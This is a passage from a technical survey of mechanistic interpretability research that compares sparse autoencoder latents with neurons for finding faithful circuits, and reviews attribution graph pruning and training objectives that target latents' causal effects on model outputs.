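The last two rows matter most for interpretability. To have few enough units to label by hand, Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a small circuit with a faithfulness just above 20%. The labels describe a sensible procedure, in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others mark where the clause begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb. But about four fifths of the model's preference for the right verb is missing from this circuit. (The 100 units in the first row are not directly comparable with the 86, because the curve averages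 four sentence types and skips the first third of the model.)

These circuits also contain units that nobody can interpret. Each SAE leaves a reconstruction error, and with SAEs on every layer the errors accumulate until the model barely works. Marks and colleagues therefore add the error vector back at each SAE and token position and treat it as one more unit. These error nodes are far coarser than latents, since each is a whole vector. Removing the error nodes for the activation vector passed between layers severely reduced the model's performance.

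*What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that including error nodes, which are black boxes, defeats the purpose of looking for an interpretable circuit. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that they also create a bad incentive. Without error nodes, a better SAE gives a more faithful circuit of the same size, but with them, whatever a poor SAE fails to encode can still reach the output. In the extreme case, a dictionary whose latents are all off has an L0 of zero, and its error nodes alone form a small, perfectly faithful circuit that explains nothing. A faithfulness curve for latents therefore needs a second curve, measured with the error nodes removed.

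However, the error nodes did not contain a full copy of the verb information. Removing a few units from the circuit eliminated the models' performance on the task even when every error node was kept.

### Circuits of the same size in the neuron basis

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the verb test on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes to the method, and finds neuron circuits about as small and as faithful as the latent circuits. Researchers had long treated the large neuron circuits in the table as evidence for dictionaries, and this result weakens that evidence.

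One change is to count an MLP layer's hidden values as neurons, rather than its output coordinates as earlier comparisons did. In this model, an MLP layer expands its input into 14,336 hidden values, applies a nonlinearity to each, and then mixes them into an output vector with 4,096 coordinates. Each hidden neuron writes to all of these coordinates, so reproducing even one neuron's effect can take thousands of them. Using the hidden values instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

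The other change is how to score the units. Integrated gradients take several backward passes and can be noisy in deep networks. The replacement, called RelP, needs only one. It treats the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants, which makes most of the model linear for the purpose of computing gradients. One product remains, because the value of a hidden neuron is

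$$h = s\,g\,u$$

where g and u are both linear in the layer's input **x** and s is now a constant. Multiplying the input by the gradient counts this product twice:

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\nabla h = s\,(g\,u + u\,g) = 2h$$

If s = 0.9, g = 2 and u = 3, the neuron's value is 5.4, but the attribution to its input is 10.8, twice as much. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the attributions add up to the neuron's value. These approximations affect only the ranking, because the faithfulness test runs on the original model.

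With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. Neurons also did well when the ranking used no contrasting prompts, and they remained competitive with SAE latents on two Gemma 2 models.

The neurons' L0 would not have led anyone to expect such a small circuit. The nonlinearity almost never outputs exactly zero, so practically all 14,336 hidden neurons in a layer are active on every token. That is more than a hundred times the L0 of most public SAEs, which is below 100. Even so, the effect on a particular output can be highly concentrated. On a six-token prompt, the 200 neurons in the circuit are less than 0.01% of the roughly 2.75 million combinations of neuron and position.

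The 200 neurons had to represent only the difference between singular and plural, because the attention heads kept running normally and the average activations supplied everything the prompts had in common. The result therefore doesn't mean that 200 neurons explain how the model writes a sentence.

### Whether anyone can read the neurons

If latents don't make circuits smaller, the argument for using them depends on whether they make circuits easier to understand. Marks and colleagues had people rate the interpretability of units from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33, random latents 53, and latents from the verb circuit 62. But the neurons in the study included output coordinates, so the ratings don't establish that latents are easier to interpret than hidden neurons.

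*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives some encouraging examples. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 neurons with high attribution. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

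That account still leaves out 234 neurons. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every circuit, much as dense latents are active on most tokens. Automatic descriptions can miss a neuron's role entirely. In a set of addition problems, one neuron's attribution almost perfectly separated sums ending in 1 from all others, but its description was about the word "and" before lists.

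### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Many learned latents are close copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They compared each latent with the layer's hidden neurons, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. They counted a latent as neuron-like if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

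Across 13 public transcoders, neuron-like latents were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for much of the latent activity in late layers. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 family, their share of latents rose from 6% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model, and their share of latent activations rose from 58% to 83%. They were much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then retrained transcoders from different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the smallest dictionary, with 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. In a dictionary with a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared, or about 2%. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, so making the dictionary thirty times larger added few reliable latents.

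They also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian lists how much each output changes with each input, so two layers can give similar outputs but have different Jacobians if they compute those outputs differently. The similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone gave about the same similarity, and the other latents alone gave about 0.05.

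When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for their output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though reconstruction was worse. Some of what the transcoder reconstructs must therefore matter little to the predictions, and reconstruction error alone would not have shown this.

Transcoders still do some things better than neurons. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the unit chosen for each phrase contained that phrase for 76% of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. Transcoder latents were also easier to interpret across their full range of activation, while neurons matched them only at their strongest activations. In a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons that each respond to several things,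 but transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a clean signal for the color.

The other latents may also be unstable partly because of how they were trained. In the TopK transcoders, many of them had barely moved from their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training from neuron directions instead, the share of latents whose input direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, with no loss in reconstruction. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same sparsity and reconstruction error but divide up the layer's computation very differently.

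### Pruning an attribution graph

The circuits for verb agreement combine many prompts. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, with active latents as nodes and the estimated effect of one latent on another as edges. Even one prompt can give a graph with far too many nodes to read, so researchers prune it by influence, a method that Anthropic popularized in 2025. They scale the absolute weights of the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1, then work backwards from the output, whose influence is 1:

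$$I_n = \sum_j \frac{|w_{n \to j}|}{\sum_i |w_{i \to j}|}\, I_j$$

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from latent P and 40% from Q. P gets half of its input from R and half from S, and Q gets all of its input from R. The influence of R is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, and that of S is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. P and Q have influences of 0.6 and 0.4, so the total is 2. If we add latents in order of influence until we reach 80% of the total, or 1.6, we keep R, P and Q and drop S.

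This is a mass count with influence as the weight, so it is just as sensitive to small shifts near the cutoff and hides effects that cancel. Keeping 80% of the influence also doesn't guarantee 80% faithfulness, which can only be checked by running the model.

### Latents near the selection cutoff

Before any pruning, the dictionary determines which latents can be nodes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows how fragile this selection is in TopK dictionaries. A latent's margin is how far its pre-activation would have to move for TopK to select or drop it.

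Suppose k = 2 and three latents have pre-activations of 4.00, 1.00 and 0.98. Removing a latent in the previous layer raises the third value to 1.02 and leaves the others unchanged. The third latent's activation rises from 0 to 1.02, and the second's falls from 1.00 to 0. A standard attribution graph misses both changes because it holds the set of active latents fixed.

Li tested this with pairs of SAEs on neighboring layers of small Pythia models. In 74–89% of cases, removing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer. When it did, the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in activation (73–84% of its squared size, on average). Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all pre-activations and applies TopK again. On one pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 74% of the true change to 12%. The problem was much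 smaller in a ReLU dictionary, because its activations rise gradually from zero instead of jumping.

Li put the predicted activations back into the model and compared the resulting change in its verb preference with the true change. The better prediction of the latents gave a worse prediction of the model's behavior.

| Prediction | Average error in the score difference |
| --- | --- |
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
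| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

In the three-latent example, the swap removes one direction from the reconstruction and adds another at about the same strength, even though the activation vector has hardly changed. The reconstruction error normally shifts to cancel most of this difference, but Li held the error fixed. The latents that switched on accounted for only 8% of the effect on verb preference, although they typically made up more than a third of the change in activation. These results suggest that which latent is just above the cutoff often matters little to the output.

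The cutoff also makes dictionaries look more different than they are. Li tried to rebuild one SAE pair's graph from another pair trained with a different seed. The reconstruction score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 using all of the second pair's latents but 0.47 using only its active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference.

### Whether the same units recur

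A small circuit for each prompt is less useful if every prompt has a different one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how consistent circuits are across prompts and how specific they are to a task, using six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers defined the prompt's circuit as the top 10% of units by attribution. The task's circuit is the set of units found in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

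| Units | Median reuse, integrated gradients | Median reuse, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Hidden neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The larger components recur, but they are not specific to a task. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With neuron circuits, removing the task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's.

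The low reuse of neurons seems to conflict with the finding that 200 neurons handled verb agreement across many sentences. The difference in set size may partly explain this, because 10% of the neurons in these models is roughly 23,000 to 35,000. Most of those probably have tiny attributions, and their ranking could easily change from prompt to prompt. Reuse was still low at 1%, but that is also more than ten times as many neurons as 200. In several tasks, removing the few neurons that did recur reduced accuracy much more than removing random neurons did.

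*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that building circuits from SAE latents did not solve the problem in preliminary tests, although latents are finer than whole layers and might have been more consistent than neurons. Circuits also varied with the attribution method. For the same task, the circuits from RelP and integrated gradients shared only 23% of their combined components, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

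### Sparse descriptions of the data

A dictionary could describe activations sparsely and still miss the variables the model computes with. If each passage of text contains only a few things, such as particular words or topics, a dictionary with a latent for each will reconstruct the activations well, even if later layers don't treat them as separate.

To represent addition, an SAE could use a hundred latents for the numbers from 0 to 99, with only one active for each number it reads. But Shabalin and Piotrowski discuss earlier work that traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons with periodic responses, like those of a neuron that tracks the last digit. The hundred latents would give short explanations of individual sums but hide the method the sums share.

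Intervention results are the main reply to this objection. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it learned to rely on gender. They found a circuit of 67 latents, judged from the latents' descriptions that 55 were unrelated to profession, and removed those 55. The table shows the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Ideally, the classifier's answers would match gender only 50% of the time.

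| | Matches profession | Matches gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% |

The researchers used the balanced biographies to choose the neurons, but did not have them when judging the latents. The latents did better despite this disadvantage, so their labels must have described something that affected the classifier. As with the interpretability ratings, the comparison is weaker evidence about hidden neurons.

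But a successful intervention doesn't prove that the model uses a latent as a separate variable. Removing the latent for 47 would probably cause errors in sums containing 47, even if the model adds with periodic neurons and has no separate mechanism for that number. A more informative test compares latents that match the model's own units with those that don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this comparison for addition in three public transcoders. Only the latents that matched the 28 neurons had strong effects, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

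## Changing the training objective: dictionaries trained for effect as well as activation

Ordinary SAE training favors latents that help to reconstruct the activation vector, whether or not later layers use them. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) studied a small model of an artificial arithmetic language and found a latent that fired exactly when the text needed one more expression to be complete. But when they forced this latent to zero, or to its largest value in either direction, the model still wrote the same number of expressions in every example they report. They then added a term to the training loss to encourage causal effects, and the resulting latents often did change the output.

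If effect matters more than the number of active latents, dictionaries trained for effect should be better than ordinary ones with the same L0. The most informative comparisons use measures that the training did not directly optimize, such as interpretability.

### Adding attribution to the loss

In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic proposed adding two terms to the ordinary SAE loss. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the language model's prediction loss with respect to the activation vector, the full loss is

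$$\underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda \underbrace{\sum_i |f_i|}_{\text{activation}} + \alpha \underbrace{\sum_i |f_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)|}_{\text{attribution}} + \beta \underbrace{|(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{g}|}_{\text{unexplained attribution}}$$

The attribution term penalizes the latents' total absolute attribution. The last term penalizes the estimated effect of the reconstruction error. Without that term, training could lower the attribution penalty by leaving influential directions out of the reconstruction. The extra computation is small if researchers save $\mathbf{g}$ with each activation vector.

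The attribution penalty mainly discourages cancellation, because opposite effects both add to it. It doesn't directly favor concentration, since on a single token, one latent with an attribution of 10 adds as much to the penalty as ten latents with an attribution of 1 each. Over many tokens, it can still favor fewer latents, because two latents that fire together will sometimes have opposite attributions, and a single latent for their sum avoids the extra penalty. But this kind of merging also produced mixed features in the synthetic experiments.

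Using the prediction loss as the output causes another problem. If the model gives the correct word "Paris" a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's score is only −0.01. Every latent then gets very little attribution, including those that made the model confident.

The team at Anthropic briefly tried the full loss on a one-layer model. The latents looked about as good as ordinary ones, but the team did not consider the trial conclusive.

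### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, stopped training the SAE to reconstruct its own input. They pass the reconstruction through the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed, and train the SAE to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones. For an SAE at layer l of a model with N layers, the loss is

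$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(k)} - \mathbf{x}^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here y is the original prediction and ŷ is the prediction from the reconstruction. The plain end-to-end version uses only the KL divergence and the activation penalty. A second version adds the last term, which keeps the activations in later layers close to their original values.

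The table compares SAEs with similar L0 at three layers of GPT-2 small. Each cell gives the increase in prediction loss, with L0 in brackets.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end | End-to-end, later layers matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token to keep the loss increase to about 0.145, while the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5. The version that matches later layers used 37 and had a slightly smaller loss increase of 0.125.

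These gains mostly show that the training worked, since a lower KL divergence usually means a lower prediction loss. Braun and colleagues anticipate the criticism that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a training target. They reply that an explanation ought to account for the model's performance, so optimizing for performance directly makes sense. This is a good reason to use the objective, but it doesn't show that the latents are easier to understand.

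To test that, they scored how well automated explanations predicted the activations of about 200 latents per SAE, in ordinary SAEs and in those that match later layers. At similar L0, the average scores did not differ significantly at any of the three layers. At similar prediction loss, the SAEs that match later layers scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10, but they also had about half as many active latents. Their better scores may therefore come from the lower L0, which training for effect made possible at that loss, rather than from a difference in the latents themselves.

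### A direction that barely affects the output

The clearest evidence that ordinary SAEs represent things the model hardly uses comes from layer 10, where Braun and colleagues examined the direction in which the activation vectors vary most. The activations' values along it are extreme on the first token of a text and much smaller elsewhere. The ordinary SAE reconstructs these values accurately at every position. The SAE trained to match later layers reconstructs them almost perfectly on the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly on the others (0.262).

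To test whether this matters, they replaced the value of this direction on all later tokens with its value from other texts. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the 29 directions with the next most variation. Yet 593 of the ordinary SAE's latents fell in a cluster that pointed partly away from this direction, compared with only two of the other SAE's.

Reconstruction error weights variation in every direction equally, so an ordinary SAE has to represent even variation that has little effect on the model's output. The latents that represent it add to L0 whenever they fire. Training on the output removes most of these latents without having to identify them first.

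### Reaching the same output by a different route

An SAE trained on the output might produce the right predictions in a way that the model itself does not. Suppose a later layer raises the score for "Paris" in response to either of two directions, but only one of them occurs on ordinary text. An SAE could write the other direction and get the same output. Its latents would then affect the output but misdescribe how the model normally works.

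Braun and colleagues raise this risk, and the plain end-to-end SAEs show signs of it. They changed the activations in later layers much more than ordinary SAEs did, and training from another random seed produced quite different latents. Some of the difference in activations is only in their length. After the first token, the reconstructions at layer 6 averaged 31% of the original vectors' length, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. The model rescales its activations before using them, so it can tolerate shorter vectors. Correcting for length reduced the mismatch considerably but did not remove it.

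Latents may also differ across seeds simply because the SAEs were trained on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates how well an SAE functions from whether retraining gives the same latents, and finds that reproducible latents need more training data than good performance does. Two SAEs can therefore do equally well on reconstruction and downstream tests while their latents still differ.

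Braun and colleagues respond to the objection by training the SAE to match later activations. With this change, the errors in late layers were very similar to those of ordinary SAEs, and the latents were stable across seeds. Matching later activations rules out routes that leave those activations visibly different, with a modest increase in L0. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may also bring back some unimportant features, because the SAE again has to reproduce activations that have little effect on the output.

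Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether training for effect produces latents with larger effects. They added the direction of an inactive latent to the activation vector at layer 6 and measured the change in the model's predictions. They compared SAEs with L0 values between 27.5 and 31.4. Directions from the plain end-to-end SAE had the least influence. When the added vector was short, directions from the ordinary SAE had more influence than those from the SAE that matches later layers, but the gap narrowed as the vector got longer.

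This is surprising for a method meant to find influential features. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the space of activation vectors, including parts the model is less sensitive to. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs then explain more of the model's performance. Like other steering tests, this one doesn't measure what latents contribute when they fire naturally.

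### Later tests on larger models

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) confirmed end-to-end training's advantage in prediction loss on larger models, using TopK SAEs with an L0 of 64. On Gemma-2-2B, end-to-end training reached a loss of 2.60 in 37 hours, while ordinary training took 59. Only the end-to-end SAE reached 2.57, after 243 hours.

Their own method reached 2.57 in 12 hours. It leaves the SAE fixed and adds small trainable matrices to the language model's weights. On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a loss of 2.67, lower than their method's 2.70. Adjusting the model also makes the objection about routes harder to answer, because the latents then feed into a different model from the one the researchers set out to explain.

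*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that SAEs trained on reconstruction error get most of the benefit of end-to-end training if the KL divergence is added for only the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. Adding it reduced the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the reconstruction by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training at an L0 of 40, 80 and 160, but not at 20.

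Even rank-2 updates to the SAE's weights, which can change them along only two directions, gave more than half of the improvement. Small additions after the SAE gave about 60%, and combining them with the short final stage added little. Karvonen concludes that these methods all correct the same simple error. If so, the lower loss is weak evidence that training for effect finds a different and better set of features.

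Full end-to-end training also did worse than ordinary training on several SAEBench tests, including RAVEL and feature absorption, even when the prediction loss was comparable. After the short final stage, ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, while TopK SAEs changed less and in no consistent direction.

Karvonen's version of end-to-end training combines the KL divergence with reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, whereas Braun and colleagues matched later layers or none, so it is not an exact replication. Karvonen suggests that the benchmark may favor neatly separated concepts, so a dictionary could be more faithful to the model and still score lower. This is possible, but it needs independent support. Karvonen did not test, for example, whether circuits made of these latents are smaller or more faithful.

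### Choosing latents by gradient

*Features that Make a Difference* introduces g-SAEs, which keep the ordinary reconstruction loss but change which latents TopK selects. The motivation is that errors of the same size can have very different effects. In GPT-2, the effect of a change to the activation vector varied by as much as a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. A g-SAE therefore ranks latents by

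$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i|\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the pre-activation and $\mathbf{g}$ is again the gradient of the prediction loss. The researchers set β to 100,000, which is less extreme than it looks because the gradients are tiny. For a typical latent in their measurements, the factor in brackets is about 3.5.

Suppose k = 2 and three latents have pre-activations of 4, 2 and 1.5. If $\beta\,|\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i|$ is 0, 0.5 and 3, the scores are 4, 3 and 6. Ordinary TopK keeps the first two latents, but a g-SAE keeps the first and third. The third latent's activation stays at 1.5 because the gradient affects only the selection. Training updates only the selected latents, so the dictionary learns to reconstruct activations from influential directions.

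At equal L0, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and degraded the model's predictions slightly less. They also had fewer inactive latents (34% compared with 43% at an L0 of 32).

The largest difference was in steering. When a latent was used for steering, the tokens it most directly promotes gained, on average, more than five times as much probability with g-SAE latents as with TopK latents, and other tokens gained less. The strongest latents were about equally strong in both, but g-SAEs had fewer latents with almost no effect. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

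Three people also rated 384 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. They found g-SAE and TopK latents similarly interpretable and end-to-end latents slightly less so. Neither these ratings nor Braun and colleagues' automated scores show that training for effect makes latents easier to understand at equal L0. However, the g-SAE results show that it can make latents more useful for steering with no apparent loss of interpretability.

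The gradient of the prediction loss depends on which word actually comes next, so selecting latents by this gradient can give the same activation vector different active latents before "Paris" and before "a". This makes it harder to treat the active latents as a description of what the model has represented so far. The selection could also pass some information about the correct word to the reconstruction, which might explain part of the small improvement in prediction loss.

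The latents' directions were also closer to their nearest neighbors than in other SAEs. If neighboring latents are near-duplicates, they could make an explanation longer at the same L0.

### Keeping the latents with the most attribution

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use attribution to decide which latents to carry over from one training run to the next. They started with a public Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then ran seven rounds of training and selection:

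1. They score the latents in the smallest group that must reconstruct the input without the rest. A latent's score is the 99th percentile, across tokens, of its absolute attribution to the prediction loss.
2. They keep the smallest set of latents whose scores add up to 90% of the group's total.
3. They train a new SAE in which these latents form a permanent core. The core keeps its encoder directions, which determine what each latent detects. Everything else starts from scratch, including the directions the latents write.

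The final core contains the 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds, about 0.3% of the dictionary. These latents may account for less than 90% of the attribution, because the 90% rule applies only to the smallest group, and the overlap between two selections can cover less than either one.

The percentile also excludes rare latents. If a latent fires on fewer than 1% of tokens, its attribution is zero on the rest, so its score is zero however large its effect is when it fires. A latent for something as rare as Arabic script could never enter the core. The core therefore contains only widely used latents, and explaining a particular answer may require others.

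Within that limit, the selection finds reusable latents. When Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a random core of the same size, the core latents almost stopped firing, but an SAE with the selected core kept using it. Few latents survived from one round to the next when the SAE could use 20 to 80 latents outside the core, but many did at 160 and 320. These higher values are close to the L0 of about 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for the same model, although the core latents add to the total here.

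On SAEBench, the SAEs with the selected core did as well as or better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in several tests, especially absorption and RAVEL, but their automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. Core latents did not count toward the limit on active latents in these SAEs, so Martin-Linares and Ling also trained a version in which they did, and got similar results. Finding the core takes several full training runs, but reusing it takes no more compute than training an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

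### Penalizing connections between latents

Even if only a few latents affect the output, each may depend on hundreds of latents in the layer before. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, try to reduce these dependencies. They train one TopK SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and add this penalty to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial f_i^{\,\text{out}}}{\partial f_j^{\,\text{in}}}\right|$$

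Each term is the rate at which an output latent changes with an input latent. Two dictionaries of 32,000 latents each have about a billion such pairs, but only pairs of active latents count. With k = 32, that leaves at most 1,024 per token. Training the two dictionaries took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds only about 10% to the time needed to train two SAEs.

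The penalty made the connections much sparser, but reconstruction was slightly worse and automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. It worked far better on a trained language model than on one with random weights, so the sparse connections probably reflect something the model learned.

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested how few connections the model needs. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients and plotted how far the model's predictions moved against the number of connections kept, much as in a faithfulness curve. A smaller area under this curve is better. In a tiny model trained on Shakespeare, Jacobian SAEs beat TopK SAEs by only 8.5% overall. The Jacobian SAEs were better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last, although the first layer contributed little to the total and was probably poorly tuned.

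Fillingham and colleagues propose another design, the Staircase SAE, in which each layer's dictionary includes the latents of all earlier layers. A feature that persists through the model can then keep the same latent. The score improved by about 60% when adjusted for the number of possible connections, but the unadjusted score got worse in most layers. The adjustment favors large dictionaries. If one dictionary doubles in size and the other triples, there are six times as many possible connections, so the adjusted score improves even if the area under the curve becomes five times as large. Someone who has to trace the connections would care more about the unadjusted score.

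*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each layer's latents to predict the active latents of the next layer. This encourages related latents to correspond across layers, while each layer keeps its own dictionary.

A stricter option is to switch off connections between latents. A cross-layer transcoder takes the input of one MLP layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. In a sparsely connected version, training also fits an on-off mask for every pair of latents in different layers and penalizes the number of connections left on. Each latent then depends on a fixed, known set of earlier latents, and nobody has to choose a threshold for ignoring weak connections.

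The main drawback is memory use. With 32,768 latents per layer, the mask for one pair of layers has about a billion entries, and a twelve-layer model has 66 pairs. Errors also build up, because each latent is computed from earlier latents instead of the model's activations. A sparse mask can also conflict with a finely divided dictionary. If there are separate latents for French, German and Spanish text but none for foreign languages in general, a later latent that responds to any foreign language needs a connection to each of them.
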